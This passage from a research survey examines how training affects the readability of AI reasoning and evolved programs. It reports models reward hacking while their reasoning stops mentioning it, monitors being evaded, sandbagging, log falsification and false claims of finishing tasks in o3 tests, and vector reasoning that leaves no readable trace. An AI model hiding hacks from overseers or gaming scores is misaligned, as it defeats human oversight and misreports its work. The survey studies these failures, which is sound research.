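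| β | Advantage needed | Possible with rewards from 0 to 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.38 | no |
| 0.01 | 0.138 | yes |
| 0.001 | 0.0138 | yes |

At a β of 0.1, the unreadable strategy would remain about 45 times rarer than the readable one even if it always succeeded and the readable one always failed. At 0.01, it would need a success rate 13.8 percentage points higher to become equally common. At 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, it would need a success rate only 1.4 points higher.

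The assumption about strategies matters here. If training could set the probability of every text separately, all correct texts would get the same reward and become more likely by the same factor. Correct readable texts would then remain a million times more common than correct unreadable ones, whatever the value of β. An unreadable strategy benefits from its higher success rate only because a model can't tell in advance which of its readable attempts will fail. Real training probably lies between these two cases.

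The formula also describes only the end point of ideal training. With 1,024 attempts per update, a strategy with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a thousand updates. A real run could finish before the reward could reinforce it, with or without a penalty.

### Training without the penalty

Olmo 3 is one of many recipes that leave out the penalty. Yue and colleagues removed it, as DAPO and Oat-Zero had, to avoid constraining what the model learns. The training objective of Ke and colleagues also omits it. A weak penalty may not preserve much anyway. When Yue and colleagues added one with a β of 0.001, the model did about as well on a single attempt as it did without the penalty, but it solved far fewer problems within 128 attempts.

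Even without a penalty, the starting model strongly influences training, because training can reinforce only what the model writes. Many methods also limit the size of each update. The version Ke and colleagues used removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved by a set fraction. This limit is measured from the model at the start of each update, so many small changes can still add up to a large one.

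Nguyen and colleagues found that a language model's internal representations change little during this kind of training. They could often approximate the trained model well by taking the starting model and assuming that its outputs change linearly with its weights. This suggests that much of the model's old way of writing survives simply because training does not disturb it.

Such inertia is weaker than a penalty because it does not reverse changes. With a KL penalty, training tends to undo new wording that brings no extra reward. Without one, the reward does not systematically favor or discourage wording that neither helps nor harms. That wording can still drift, since some words will happen to appear more often in the successful attempts in any batch. In principle, the mismatch that Marek and Ryabinin describe could also shift it, though the effect on readability is unknown. The starting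 model's influence is probably weakest in long training on hard problems, which, according to Nguyen and colleagues, is also what moves a model furthest from its original representations.

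## When a language model proposes the changes

In classical genetic programming, mutation and crossover change code without using information about what it means. Since 2023, several systems have kept evolutionary selection but let a language model write the changes. Other researchers instead make blind changes to a pretrained language model. Comparing these approaches helps show whether readability depends on how a search selects candidates, where the changes come from, or where the search starts.

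### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind (2023) introduced FunSearch, which searches for mathematical solutions by evolving functions written in code. It starts with a simple program, prompts a language model for variants of the better programs found so far, and runs and scores each variant. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) compare FunSearch with its successor, AlphaEvolve. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines and used millions of samples from small models. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples from stronger models.

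An AlphaEvolve user supplies an initial program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. In each cycle, AlphaEvolve draws a parent program and a few others as inspiration from its database, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A language model replies with edits, each pairing a passage from the parent with its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the evaluation function and stores the new program with its scores. The database favours high scores but also preserves variety, so the search keeps exploring.

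Much of the improvement still depends on selection. When Novikov and colleagues gave the language model the same initial program every time instead of the best programs so far, they got worse results on both of their test problems.

Other groups have built open versions of AlphaEvolve. The one in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026. Beyer (2026), a product manager at Google, describes the code AlphaEvolve returns as "human-readable".

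### A short rule with a misleading name

The best example of such code assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't take more jobs even if half its processors are idle, so a good rule avoids using up one resource while the other is left over. AlphaEvolve started from the rule Google was already using and evolved this one:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

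Here c and m are the shares of a machine's free processor capacity and free memory that the job would take. The job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to some other objectives.

| c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −3.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −5.25 |

The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and more than 2 when they differ, so the rule avoids machines where the job would use up one resource much faster than the other. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources.

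The language model's code looks like an engineer's, but its variable names are misleading. The program calls the two shares `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`, but a residual is normally what is left over, and these numbers measure what the job would take. A reader who trusted the names would conclude that the rule favors machines that the job almost fills, when it favors machines with plenty of room.

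Google preferred this rule to one trained by deep reinforcement learning because this rule performed better and engineers could interpret and debug it. The second reason is a form of legibility pressure, applied after the search. AlphaEvolve can also apply such pressure during the search, by having a language model grade each program for qualities such as simplicity and adding the grade to the program's scores.

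Even without such a grade, the language model tends to explain its code in comments. In a program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, it added a comment that some random noise was there "to help with exploration". Comments don't affect the evaluation score, but they may still give a program an indirect advantage, because the language model has to read a program before improving it, and clearer programs may be easier to improve. Crossover in genetic programming doesn't involve reading the code, so clear code has no such advantage there.

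### Programs that are hard to interpret

Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve in two ways, and only one tended to produce readable programs. In the other, called search mode, each program has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far, such as a dense packing of shapes. The program's score is the quality of the object it finds. The final object often comes from a chain of specialized programs. Georgiev and colleagues say these programs can't easily be interpreted, although mathematicians can study the object itself. The team used search mode where they did not care about interpretability.

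In generalizer mode, the program has to construct the object for any size n, and its score depends on its results for many sizes, so a trick that works for only one size gains little. When the researchers wanted interpretable programs, they showed AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small n, which seemed to encourage more fundamental ideas. Miller and colleagues did not score their evolved multipliers across many sizes.

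A general construction can still be obscure. One of the problems concerned Nikodym sets, which are defined on a grid of points whose coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime and arithmetic wraps around at p, as on a clock. A set of points is a Nikodym set if every point in the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to find the smallest such set. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve built a promising one from complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse with Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning. The mathematicians then reworked the approach by hand, using simpler surfaces and some ideas from probability. Their construction was better than both AlphaEvolve's and the best one previously known, so a good result did not require the complicated surfaces.

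People also influence these searches by reacting to the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

### Why these programs do not bloat

The language model is a more likely reason for the difference than the fact that the search is among programs. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that searching among programs favours simple, structured objects, because many elegant objects have short descriptions in code. But genetic programming also searches among programs, and the programs it produces tend to bloat.

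Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve (*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, 2026). The best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the initial one on mathematical problems, but about the same length on competitive programming problems. However, each run had only 100 steps, while Langdon's bloated programs evolved for thousands of generations.

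These programs contain other kinds of clutter. On the mathematical problems, the number of numerical constants grew faster than the code, to 1.7 times the initial count. Adjusting a constant was the most common type of edit, though not the most useful. About 30 percent of the lines added during a run were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted earlier.

Pelleriti and colleagues also took the prompts from 36 moments when a run had found a new best program, and gave each one to a language model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached 76 percent of the original score. Much of an evolved program's exact text is therefore accidental, and someone studying it could spend a long time looking for a reason behind a constant or a line that has none.

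### Prompts that describe their own exploits

The text that evolves can also be a prompt, the instructions that a language model receives before its task. GEPA, which Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts with one prompt and builds a pool. In each round, it selects a prompt from the pool and has one model try a small batch of tasks with it. A second model reads the prompt, the attempts and their rewards, then writes a revised prompt. If the revision earns a higher average reward on the same batch, GEPA tests it on a separate set of tasks and adds it to the pool.

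GEPA chooses which prompt to revise from those that score best on at least one task, rather than always revising the one with the best average. Suppose prompt A scores 0.9 and 0.1 on two tasks, B scores 0.6 on both, and C scores 0.5 on both. B has the highest average, but GEPA can also choose A because it is best on the first task. It does not choose C, which is best on neither. This keeps one early success from dominating the search.

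Biddulph and Carroll used GEPA when they compared evolved prompts with reinforcement learning. Besides the multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, they built two tasks with flawed rewards. In one, simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true. The reward favoured agreement if the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI, and a sensible answer if the user was sceptical. In the other, the model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and list possible flaws in its own answer. Another model graded the whole response, so admitting a flaw could lower the reward.

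The executor was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and three leading models took turns as the optimizer. An AI judge decided whether each prompt or chain of thought stated the exploit. The study's AI judges agreed with human annotators on 88 percent of labels, while the annotators agreed with each other on 93 percent. In all three tasks, the prompts were a more reliable guide to frequent hacking than the chains of thought. The prompts often described the exploit in detail, whereas the chains of thought usually mentioned it only in passing. In the task involving delusional ideas, the chains of thought rarely explained why the executor contradicted some users and not others.

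A readable exploit is also easier to remove. Biddulph and Carroll told a language model which exploit to look for and had it delete the relevant instructions. The models then hacked less often, did better on the intended task, and earned less of the flawed reward. Removing an exploit from a trained model would mean finding it among billions of parameters.

Reinforcement learning took roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts to converge as GEPA. But in two of the three tasks, no prompt fully matched reinforcement learning's reward. The optimizers also seemed unlikely to suggest exploits unless asked. Showing them high-scoring answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning helped, but adding that model's chain of thought brought no significant gain.

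A prompt can leave out bad behaviour that the executor shows without being told. In an early version of the word-chain task, the executor rarely criticized itself whatever the prompt said, so the prompts did not need to mention this exploit. An evolved prompt at best describes what has to change from the starting model, not everything the model does. The study also covered only one executor, and in rare cases the prompts caused hacking indirectly.

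### Blind changes to a pretrained model

Evolution strategies instead change the language model itself, by adding random numbers to its pretrained parameters. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Xin Qiu and colleagues applied this method to models with billions of parameters, using only 30 altered copies per update. It outperformed standard reinforcement learning methods on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target.

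Another of their experiments tried to make the model more concise by rewarding answers only for having the right length. With little or no KL penalty, models trained with reinforcement learning could exploit this reward by producing short nonsense. The researchers did not see this with evolution strategies, even without a KL penalty. They suggest that exploits are harder to find when the method has to improve the average score of many altered copies of a model rather than the score of a single model.

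*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), by Immanuel Abdi and colleagues, found that evolution strategies, which change parameters blindly, performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning on mathematics and reasoning, but that the models lost much more of what they could do before. The updates changed more of the parameters than reinforcement learning's did and were orders of magnitude larger overall.

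A simple calculation suggests why. If the score rises steadily in one direction and does not depend on any other, and an update uses n randomly altered copies of a model with d parameters, the useful part of the update is about √(n/d) times its total length. For 30 copies and seven billion parameters, that is about one part in 15,000. The rest is random movement, most of which may be harmless, but the reward does not correct the part that damages other abilities. Readable reasoning would be just as unprotected if the score did not depend on it. Neither paper set out to measure how well people could follow the models' reasoning, so this is a prediction.

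### Proofs that need no reader

A proof assistant such as Lean can completely check whether a formal mathematical proof is correct. It accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, regardless of how clear the proof is.

A proof can establish that something is true without making it clear why. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n². You can prove this by checking that 1 = 1² and that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² always gives (n + 1)². You can also arrange n² dots in a square and add an L-shaped border of 2n + 1 dots to make the next square. Both proofs are conclusive, but the picture also shows why adding odd numbers produces squares.

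Georgiev and colleagues used several AI systems to find and check proofs about Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction, Deep Think proved a formula for its size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. This proof revealed a link to elliptic curves, which explained an unexpected term in the estimate of the set's size. AI-written proofs can therefore contain explanations, though a proof can pass a checker without one.

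By September 2026, AI systems were solving major open problems. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that 25 Fields Medal winners issued a declaration a week after one of the biggest was solved. In the declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. The signatories object that AI solutions are often rushed out before anyone has isolated the new methods or written them up properly.

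Solving a famous problem was a good measure of understanding partly because only people could do it. A mathematician usually has to understand a proof to build it, just as an engineer has to understand a multiplier to design it. This legibility pressure disappears when one machine searches for the proof and another checks it. According to the declaration, the companies' goals give them little reason to do the work that understanding requires, though it doesn't claim that people can't understand AI-written proofs.

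Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes over time. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. It may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI system's work too. But mathematicians can usually explain the parts of a proof they wrote themselves, while people interpreting a machine's proof may have to start from the text alone.

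In Tao's experience, machine search can also help mathematicians understand a problem. Google DeepMind (2026) quotes him as saying that AlphaEvolve "greatly improves our intuition" about optimization problems, because mathematicians can quickly test their guesses and then look for rigorous proofs. Mathematicians who work this way use the search results to guide their further work.

### Selection, variation and starting point

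The clearest comparison is between methods of optimizing prompts. Biddulph and Carroll point out that some methods search for effective prompts by replacing individual tokens, and that the results can be illegible. GEPA also selects prompts that work well, but its prompts are in English because a language model writes them. The methods have been used for different tasks, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that legibility depends more on the source of the changes than on selection. It also suggests that having a language model follow the prompts is not enough to keep them readable, since language models respond to illegible prompts too.

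Starting with a readable program seems to protect readability less than having a language model propose the changes. The model brings human habits to every version it rewrites, while blind changes can gradually remove whatever was readable at the start. Evolution strategies test this less directly, because they change a model's weights blindly but the altered model still writes the text.

Selection can still override the language model's tendencies. AlphaEvolve's search mode rewards any program that finds a better object in the time allowed, and the resulting programs are hard to interpret. Programs from its generalizer mode, which rewards constructions that work for many sizes, are often clearer.

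In reinforcement learning of language models, as in AlphaEvolve, a language model writes each new attempt. But AlphaEvolve and GEPA normally leave that model unchanged, so its habits stay the same from the first version to the last. Reinforcement learning trains the model that writes the attempts, and if its habits drift, its later attempts will start from the changed habits. Novikov and colleagues mention a system by Surina and colleagues that evolves programs while also training the model that proposes them. Running such a system with and without the training, and comparing how well people can read the programs, would show how much readability depends on leaving the proposing model unchanged.

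## Training experiments that add or remove pressure on written reasoning

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook trained small networks to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. Each network first learned to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people, then practised against a second network, with the value of the items it obtained as its reward. When both networks kept learning, they drifted away from human language. The researchers therefore trained only one network and kept the other fixed. They also made one update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates.

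Both remedies are forms of legibility pressure. A fixed partner that learned from people responds sensibly only to language close to their English, whereas two partners that learn together can settle on any code that lets them reach deals. The trained network still drifted somewhat. Its perplexity on human messages was 5.86, compared with 5.47 for a network that only imitated people, so it predicted people's wording slightly less well. Lewis and colleagues point out that this may reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse language. When the two networks bargained with each other, the trained one averaged 7.1 points out of 10 and the imitator 4.2.

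### Solutions that people struggled to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) measured how outcome-based training affects human readers. They started with a model from the GPT-4 family that had learned from human-written mathematics, then trained it on grade-school word problems and rewarded only correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. A small KL penalty did not prevent this.

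The researchers then gave solutions from three points in training to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each was correct. The contractors could reliably judge solutions from the starting model. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they were slower with solutions from the trained model and made nearly twice as many errors. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a human check would be most useful.

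This is direct evidence that rewarding outcomes alone can make readable reasoning less readable while accuracy improves. Part of the effect may come from length, since a long solution is hard to check in 45 seconds even if it is clear. The experiment does not establish whether the odd passages helped the model find its answers or were only harmless clutter, like the padding in evolved programs.

### The cost of restoring legibility

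Kirchner and colleagues used a prover-verifier game to restore legibility. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In each round, the verifier trains first. The prover then trains in two roles, assigned at random by its instructions. In both roles it should convince the verifier, but the helpful role calls for correct solutions and the sneaky role for incorrect ones. The next verifier trains on the sneaky solutions, so a trick that worked in one round tends to fail in the next.

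The most effective reward compares the verifier's score for each solution with the average score for several solutions to the same problem. A solution with a score above the average earns the difference if its correctness fits the prover's role and loses the same amount if it does not. Any other solution gets −1. Here is how the helpful prover might fare with four solutions:

| Solution | Verifier's score relative to the average | Reward |
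|---|---|---|
| incorrect but convincing | 2 | −2 |
| correct and convincing | 1 | 1 |
| correct but unconvincing | −1 | −1 |
| incorrect and unconvincing | −2 | −1 |

The legibility pressure comes from the third row, because a correct answer with a poor explanation does no better than a wrong one.

Over several rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's. But the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when rewarded for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its final accuracy at about 60 percent, compared with 80 percent for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

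The result also depended on the size of the verifier. Verifiers trained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power worked similarly well. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose writing was hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover led to strong performance but poor legibility. The researchers suspect that a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, though they could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. If the pattern holds, having an AI model read the reasoning does not ensure that people can follow it, because a strong enough model may accept text that people would find obscure.

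Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the tax, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. Kim and Lee gave these two roles to separate models. They trained a solver for correctness alone, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's answer. If that answer was wrong, they reversed the reward, so the translator lost points for a convincing rewrite.

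| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6 |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0 |
| Solver with translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

The tax almost disappeared. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, but they observed that the text became shorter and more structured. They also note that the ordinary game did not let the prover reason before writing its solution, which may explain some of the prover's low accuracy.

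However, the translator is rewarded for reaching the same answer as the solver and convincing the verifier, and it can do both with steps that the solver never took. The translation may be enough to check whether an answer is right, but it does not help someone who wants to know how the solver reached that answer or whether it considered cheating.

### Adding readability to R1

DeepSeek faced a similar choice between performance and readability on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixed languages in R1-Zero's reasoning to the pretrained model, which had learned from several languages, mainly English and Chinese.

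DeepSeek started R1 off with thousands of conversational examples and then added this reward for keeping to one language:

language consistency = words in the target language / all words

A chain of thought with 180 English words out of 200 would score 0.9 on an English problem. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek used only simple rules for the rewards at this stage, because the model might learn to exploit a neural network grader during large-scale training. DeepSeek then trained the model on about 800,000 samples, including the best of the model's own responses and material that did not involve reasoning. A final round of reinforcement learning added reward models for human preferences, to make R1 more helpful and less harmful.

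DeepSeek also tested the language reward separately on a smaller model. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages during training. With it, the language stayed consistent, while mathematics scores were about the same and programming scores fell slightly. This loss in performance is much smaller than the legibility tax that Kirchner and colleagues found, but the reward is also much easier to satisfy. A string of unrelated English words would earn the full reward, and so would ordinary English words used with a private meaning, as in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. R1 still often mixes nonsensical phrases into its reasoning.

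DeepSeek changed several things at once between R1-Zero and R1, so comparing them can't show which change helped most. The human-like examples may have mattered more than the reward, because they changed the starting point for reinforcement learning.

### What reward models favour

R1's final training stage included reward models trained on human preferences, which might favour clear reasoning because people prefer responses they can follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito tested this using a definition of legibility that does not require human judges. They gave a weak language model the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning, let it continue, and recorded whether it reached the right answer. They repeated this with progressively longer portions. Their legibility score, called transfer utility, is the weak model's average success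 over all the cut-off points.

Suppose a weak model reads a strong model's reasoning one fifth at a time, and its accuracy after each fifth is 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent. The transfer utility is the average, 60 percent. If the weak model gets every answer wrong until it has read the whole text, which contains the answer, the transfer utility is only 20 percent.

The researchers applied this measure to 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 openly available models, covering competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam. More accurate models tended to be slightly less useful to weak ones, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, at 81 percent, but ranked eleventh for transfer utility. OpenReasoning-32B ranked second for transfer utility, with an accuracy of 58 percent.

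They then scored the traces with three reward models, two that grade whole responses and one that grades individual steps. On the 1,761 problems that all 12 models had solved, the correlation between a trace's reward score and its transfer utility was between −0.09 and 0.02. The scores were therefore almost unrelated to this kind of legibility. Training a model to maximize them would probably not make its traces more legible in this sense, although the researchers did not run that experiment.

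Transfer utility only partly measures how readable a trace is to people. It tends to be higher for longer traces, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked third despite its nonsensical phrases. A weak model may benefit from a long text that a person would find exhausting. The measure still has some practical relevance, since weak models that checked mathematical reasoning for errors raised fewer false alarms about traces from models with high transfer utility. On the science questions, this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for length.

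### How pressure on answers reaches the reasoning

A developer who wants to know what a model is thinking has a reason not to grade its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that a chain of thought may contain things that the reward discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. To preserve this information, OpenAI had proposed showing only the answers to the monitor used in training, a program that looks for bad behaviour. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) shows that training with such a monitor can still lead a model to hide bad behaviour in its reasoning.

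The paper identifies two ways this happens. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalize and write safe-looking reasoning too. Second, the policy gradient update applies to the whole attempt, including the reasoning, so it reinforces reasoning that tends to come before approved answers. Suppose that half of a model's attempts contain innocuous-looking reasoning and half contain frank reasoning about a forbidden shortcut. The monitor approves 90 percent of the answers in the first group and 60 percent in the second, because the answer tends to match the reasoning before it. The average reward is 0.75, so innocuous-looking attempts score 0.15 above average and frank ones 0.15 below. The update therefore makes frank reasoning rarer, even though the monitor sees only the answers.

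The first effect should be weaker if separate networks write the reasoning and the answer. The second should be weaker if the monitor's verdict changes only the probabilities of the answer tokens. The paper introduces a mitigation for each effect and reports that, compared with ordinary training, they improved the trade-off between task performance and how well a monitor could detect bad behaviour from the reasoning.

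The final stage of R1's training, which rewarded helpful responses, may likewise have made its reasoning more conversational. Avoiding all pressure on the reasoning is therefore hard, even for a developer who never grades it.

### An accident at Google

Readable reasoning can still leave out what matters most. Google described an example in October 2026, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduce the company's approach to the model's safety, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the details. A penalty for reward hacking had accidentally acted on the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run of this kind that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the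 results:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | up 26 percent |
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | down 61 percent |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2 to 36.4 percent |

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

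The number of hacks that the model openly admitted to may have fallen by much less than the 61 percent figure suggests. If hacks rose by 26 percent, as their signs in the solutions did, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks then rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell only from 89 to 80. On this estimate, a careful reader could still have noticed most hacks, but someone counting suspicious words would have thought that hacking was declining when it was increasing.

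None of these figures is evidence that the reasoning became harder to read. A person could presumably follow each sentence as easily as before and still not learn that the model had taken a shortcut. Similarly, the sneaky solutions in the prover-verifier game contained several obvious mistakes in early rounds, but later ones had subtle flaws in otherwise sound arguments. Contractors caught fewer sneaky solutions over time, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of their study had design flaws.

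Legibility pressure can therefore help or harm oversight, depending on what it rewards. A reward for using one language has no obvious effect on honesty. A penalty for mentioning a hack teaches the model to stop mentioning it, which is easier than learning not to hack. Light pressure of this second kind can still be useful, since *CoT Monitoring* reports that adding a reasoning monitor to the reward produced more capable and better-aligned agents when optimization was limited.

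According to The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research cites evidence that models rationalize more and fool monitors more often as the behaviour rewarded in training moves further from their stated values. Schoen therefore regards messy, jargon-filled reasoning as a relatively good sign. But messiness alone is weak evidence of honesty, because it may only mean that nobody has polished the text, which could still omit the reasons for what the model does.

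Google's accident resembles those for which Redwood Research criticised Anthropic. One of Anthropic's accidents affected about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes and was at least the second of its kind. Redwood Research credits OpenAI with apparently avoiding pressure on its models' written reasoning, and notes that those models seem to describe intentions to misbehave quite readily.

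### How easily a model can leave human language

A model freed from the pressure to be readable will not necessarily find a better private language quickly. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* used reinforcement learning to reward a small model for both correct answers and illegible reasoning, but the model never found illegible reasoning that was useful for mathematics. A search that starts from human language has to pass through intermediate stages that still work, and half-garbled mathematics is usually worse than plain mathematics.

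Developers can avoid this obstacle by not requiring the model to reason in words. Ordinarily, a language model's last layer produces a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long, and the model converts it into a probability for every token. The program picks one token, and the model reads it as its next input. With 100,000 possible tokens, each choice passes on at most log₂(100,000), or about 17, bits. A vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold 64,000 bits, though a network would use only part of that capacity.

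In late 2024, researchers at Meta introduced Coconut, a method that feeds a model's internal vector back in as its next input during reasoning, without first converting it to a word. They trained the model on written examples of reasoning, replacing the steps with vectors a few at a time while the model learned to predict the remaining text. They did not use reinforcement learning. With GPT-2, a small and old model, the results depended on the task. On grade-school mathematics, Coconut reached 34.1 percent accuracy, compared with 42.9 percent for written reasoning and 16.5 percent for no reasoning. On a logic task that required searching through many connections, it reached 97.0 percent, compared with 77.5 percent for written reasoning.

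These results show that reasoning in vectors can work on a small scale and can beat text where a model benefits from keeping several possibilities open. They don't show that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks in a leading model. The incidents at Google and Anthropic both involved written reasoning, so in 2026 these companies were still training models that reason in text.

A model that reasons in vectors has no trace in the sense used so far, because its intermediate steps are part of its mechanism. Those steps contain no words that a language-consistency reward could count or a contractor could check. Analysts could use probes to look for plans, as they did in the Sokoban network, but there they could use the network's grid to decide where to look, and a general reasoning vector has no such layout. A translator like Kim and Lee's could write an explanation for each answer, but the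 explanation would not have to describe the steps the model carried out in vectors.

Reasoning in vectors also removes both reasons Korbak and colleagues gave for expecting written reasoning to stay readable. Vectors can replace text as working memory, and the habit of using words as people do has no effect where the model writes no words.

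## What the written reasoning of released models looks like

On one graduate-level chemistry question, DeepSeek's R1 reasoned in long but ordinary English, while OpenAI's o3 mixed the chemistry with lines such as "But vantage illusions parted." The writer nostalgebraist posted this comparison on LessWrong in a debate about where such text comes from. If training on outcomes alone tends to produce it, other models should come to write like o3 unless their developers intervene. It may instead be peculiar to o3.

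### The vocabulary of o3

The odd words are common in o3's reasoning. One participant in the LessWrong debate cites word counts from a 2025 study by Bronson Schoen and colleagues on training models against scheming (covertly working against the people in charge). "Overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in web text, and the odd words were more common in answers to science questions than in tests of scheming.

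OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, examines when some of this language arose in o3's training. They studied part of the reinforcement learning that improved o3's capabilities, before any safety training. During this period, the model reasoned more and more about how its work might be scored or watched, even when nothing in the task referred to scoring or monitoring. They call this metagaming. In alignment tests, the share of runs in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although it had not trained on such tasks.

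Some ordinary words changed meaning during this training. At first, o3 rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator", but later it used them more often, and increasingly for whatever might be monitoring or scoring it from outside the task. "Redwood", from the name of the safety organization Redwood Research, came to refer to many things connected with deception, evaluation or alignment. Across five tests, o3 wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

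This is semantic drift, but much harder to notice than "vantage illusions parted". "Watchers might check" is good English, so a reader may not realize that "watchers" has become a standing term for a grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these terms only through extensive manual reading, and a legibility score could easily miss them.

In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming became steadily more common while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. In another test, the model's reasoning about evaluation increased over training when the researchers told it that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment, but not when they said that a score below the threshold would. Much of this reasoning therefore seems to respond to the situation and is not just filler.

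### What safety training changed

The released o3 sometimes gets stuck repeating words, as in "disclaim disclaim illusions". Schoen reports that this repetition was much rarer before safety training and concludes that safety training largely caused it. This was surprising because that training included supervised examples of reasoning, which might be expected to make the text more readable. Training a model directly on its reasoning therefore does not always apply legibility pressure.

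Safety training also had very different effects on metagaming from one test to another:

| Test | Metagaming before and after (%) | Misaligned actions before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9 → 2.7 | 95.2 → 0.7 |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1 → 58.3 | not given |
| Deliberately scoring badly | 23.5 → 54.5 | 1.7 → 10.8 |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the first row means the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. The accidental penalty at Google stopped only the written mentions of hacking.

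### Foreign words and human shorthand

Language mixing is easier to count than changes of meaning. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a later coding model, Apollo Research reports that 0.55 percent of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016 percent for GPT-5 and 0.012 percent for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense in context, so a reader who knew both languages could have followed them. They were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops.

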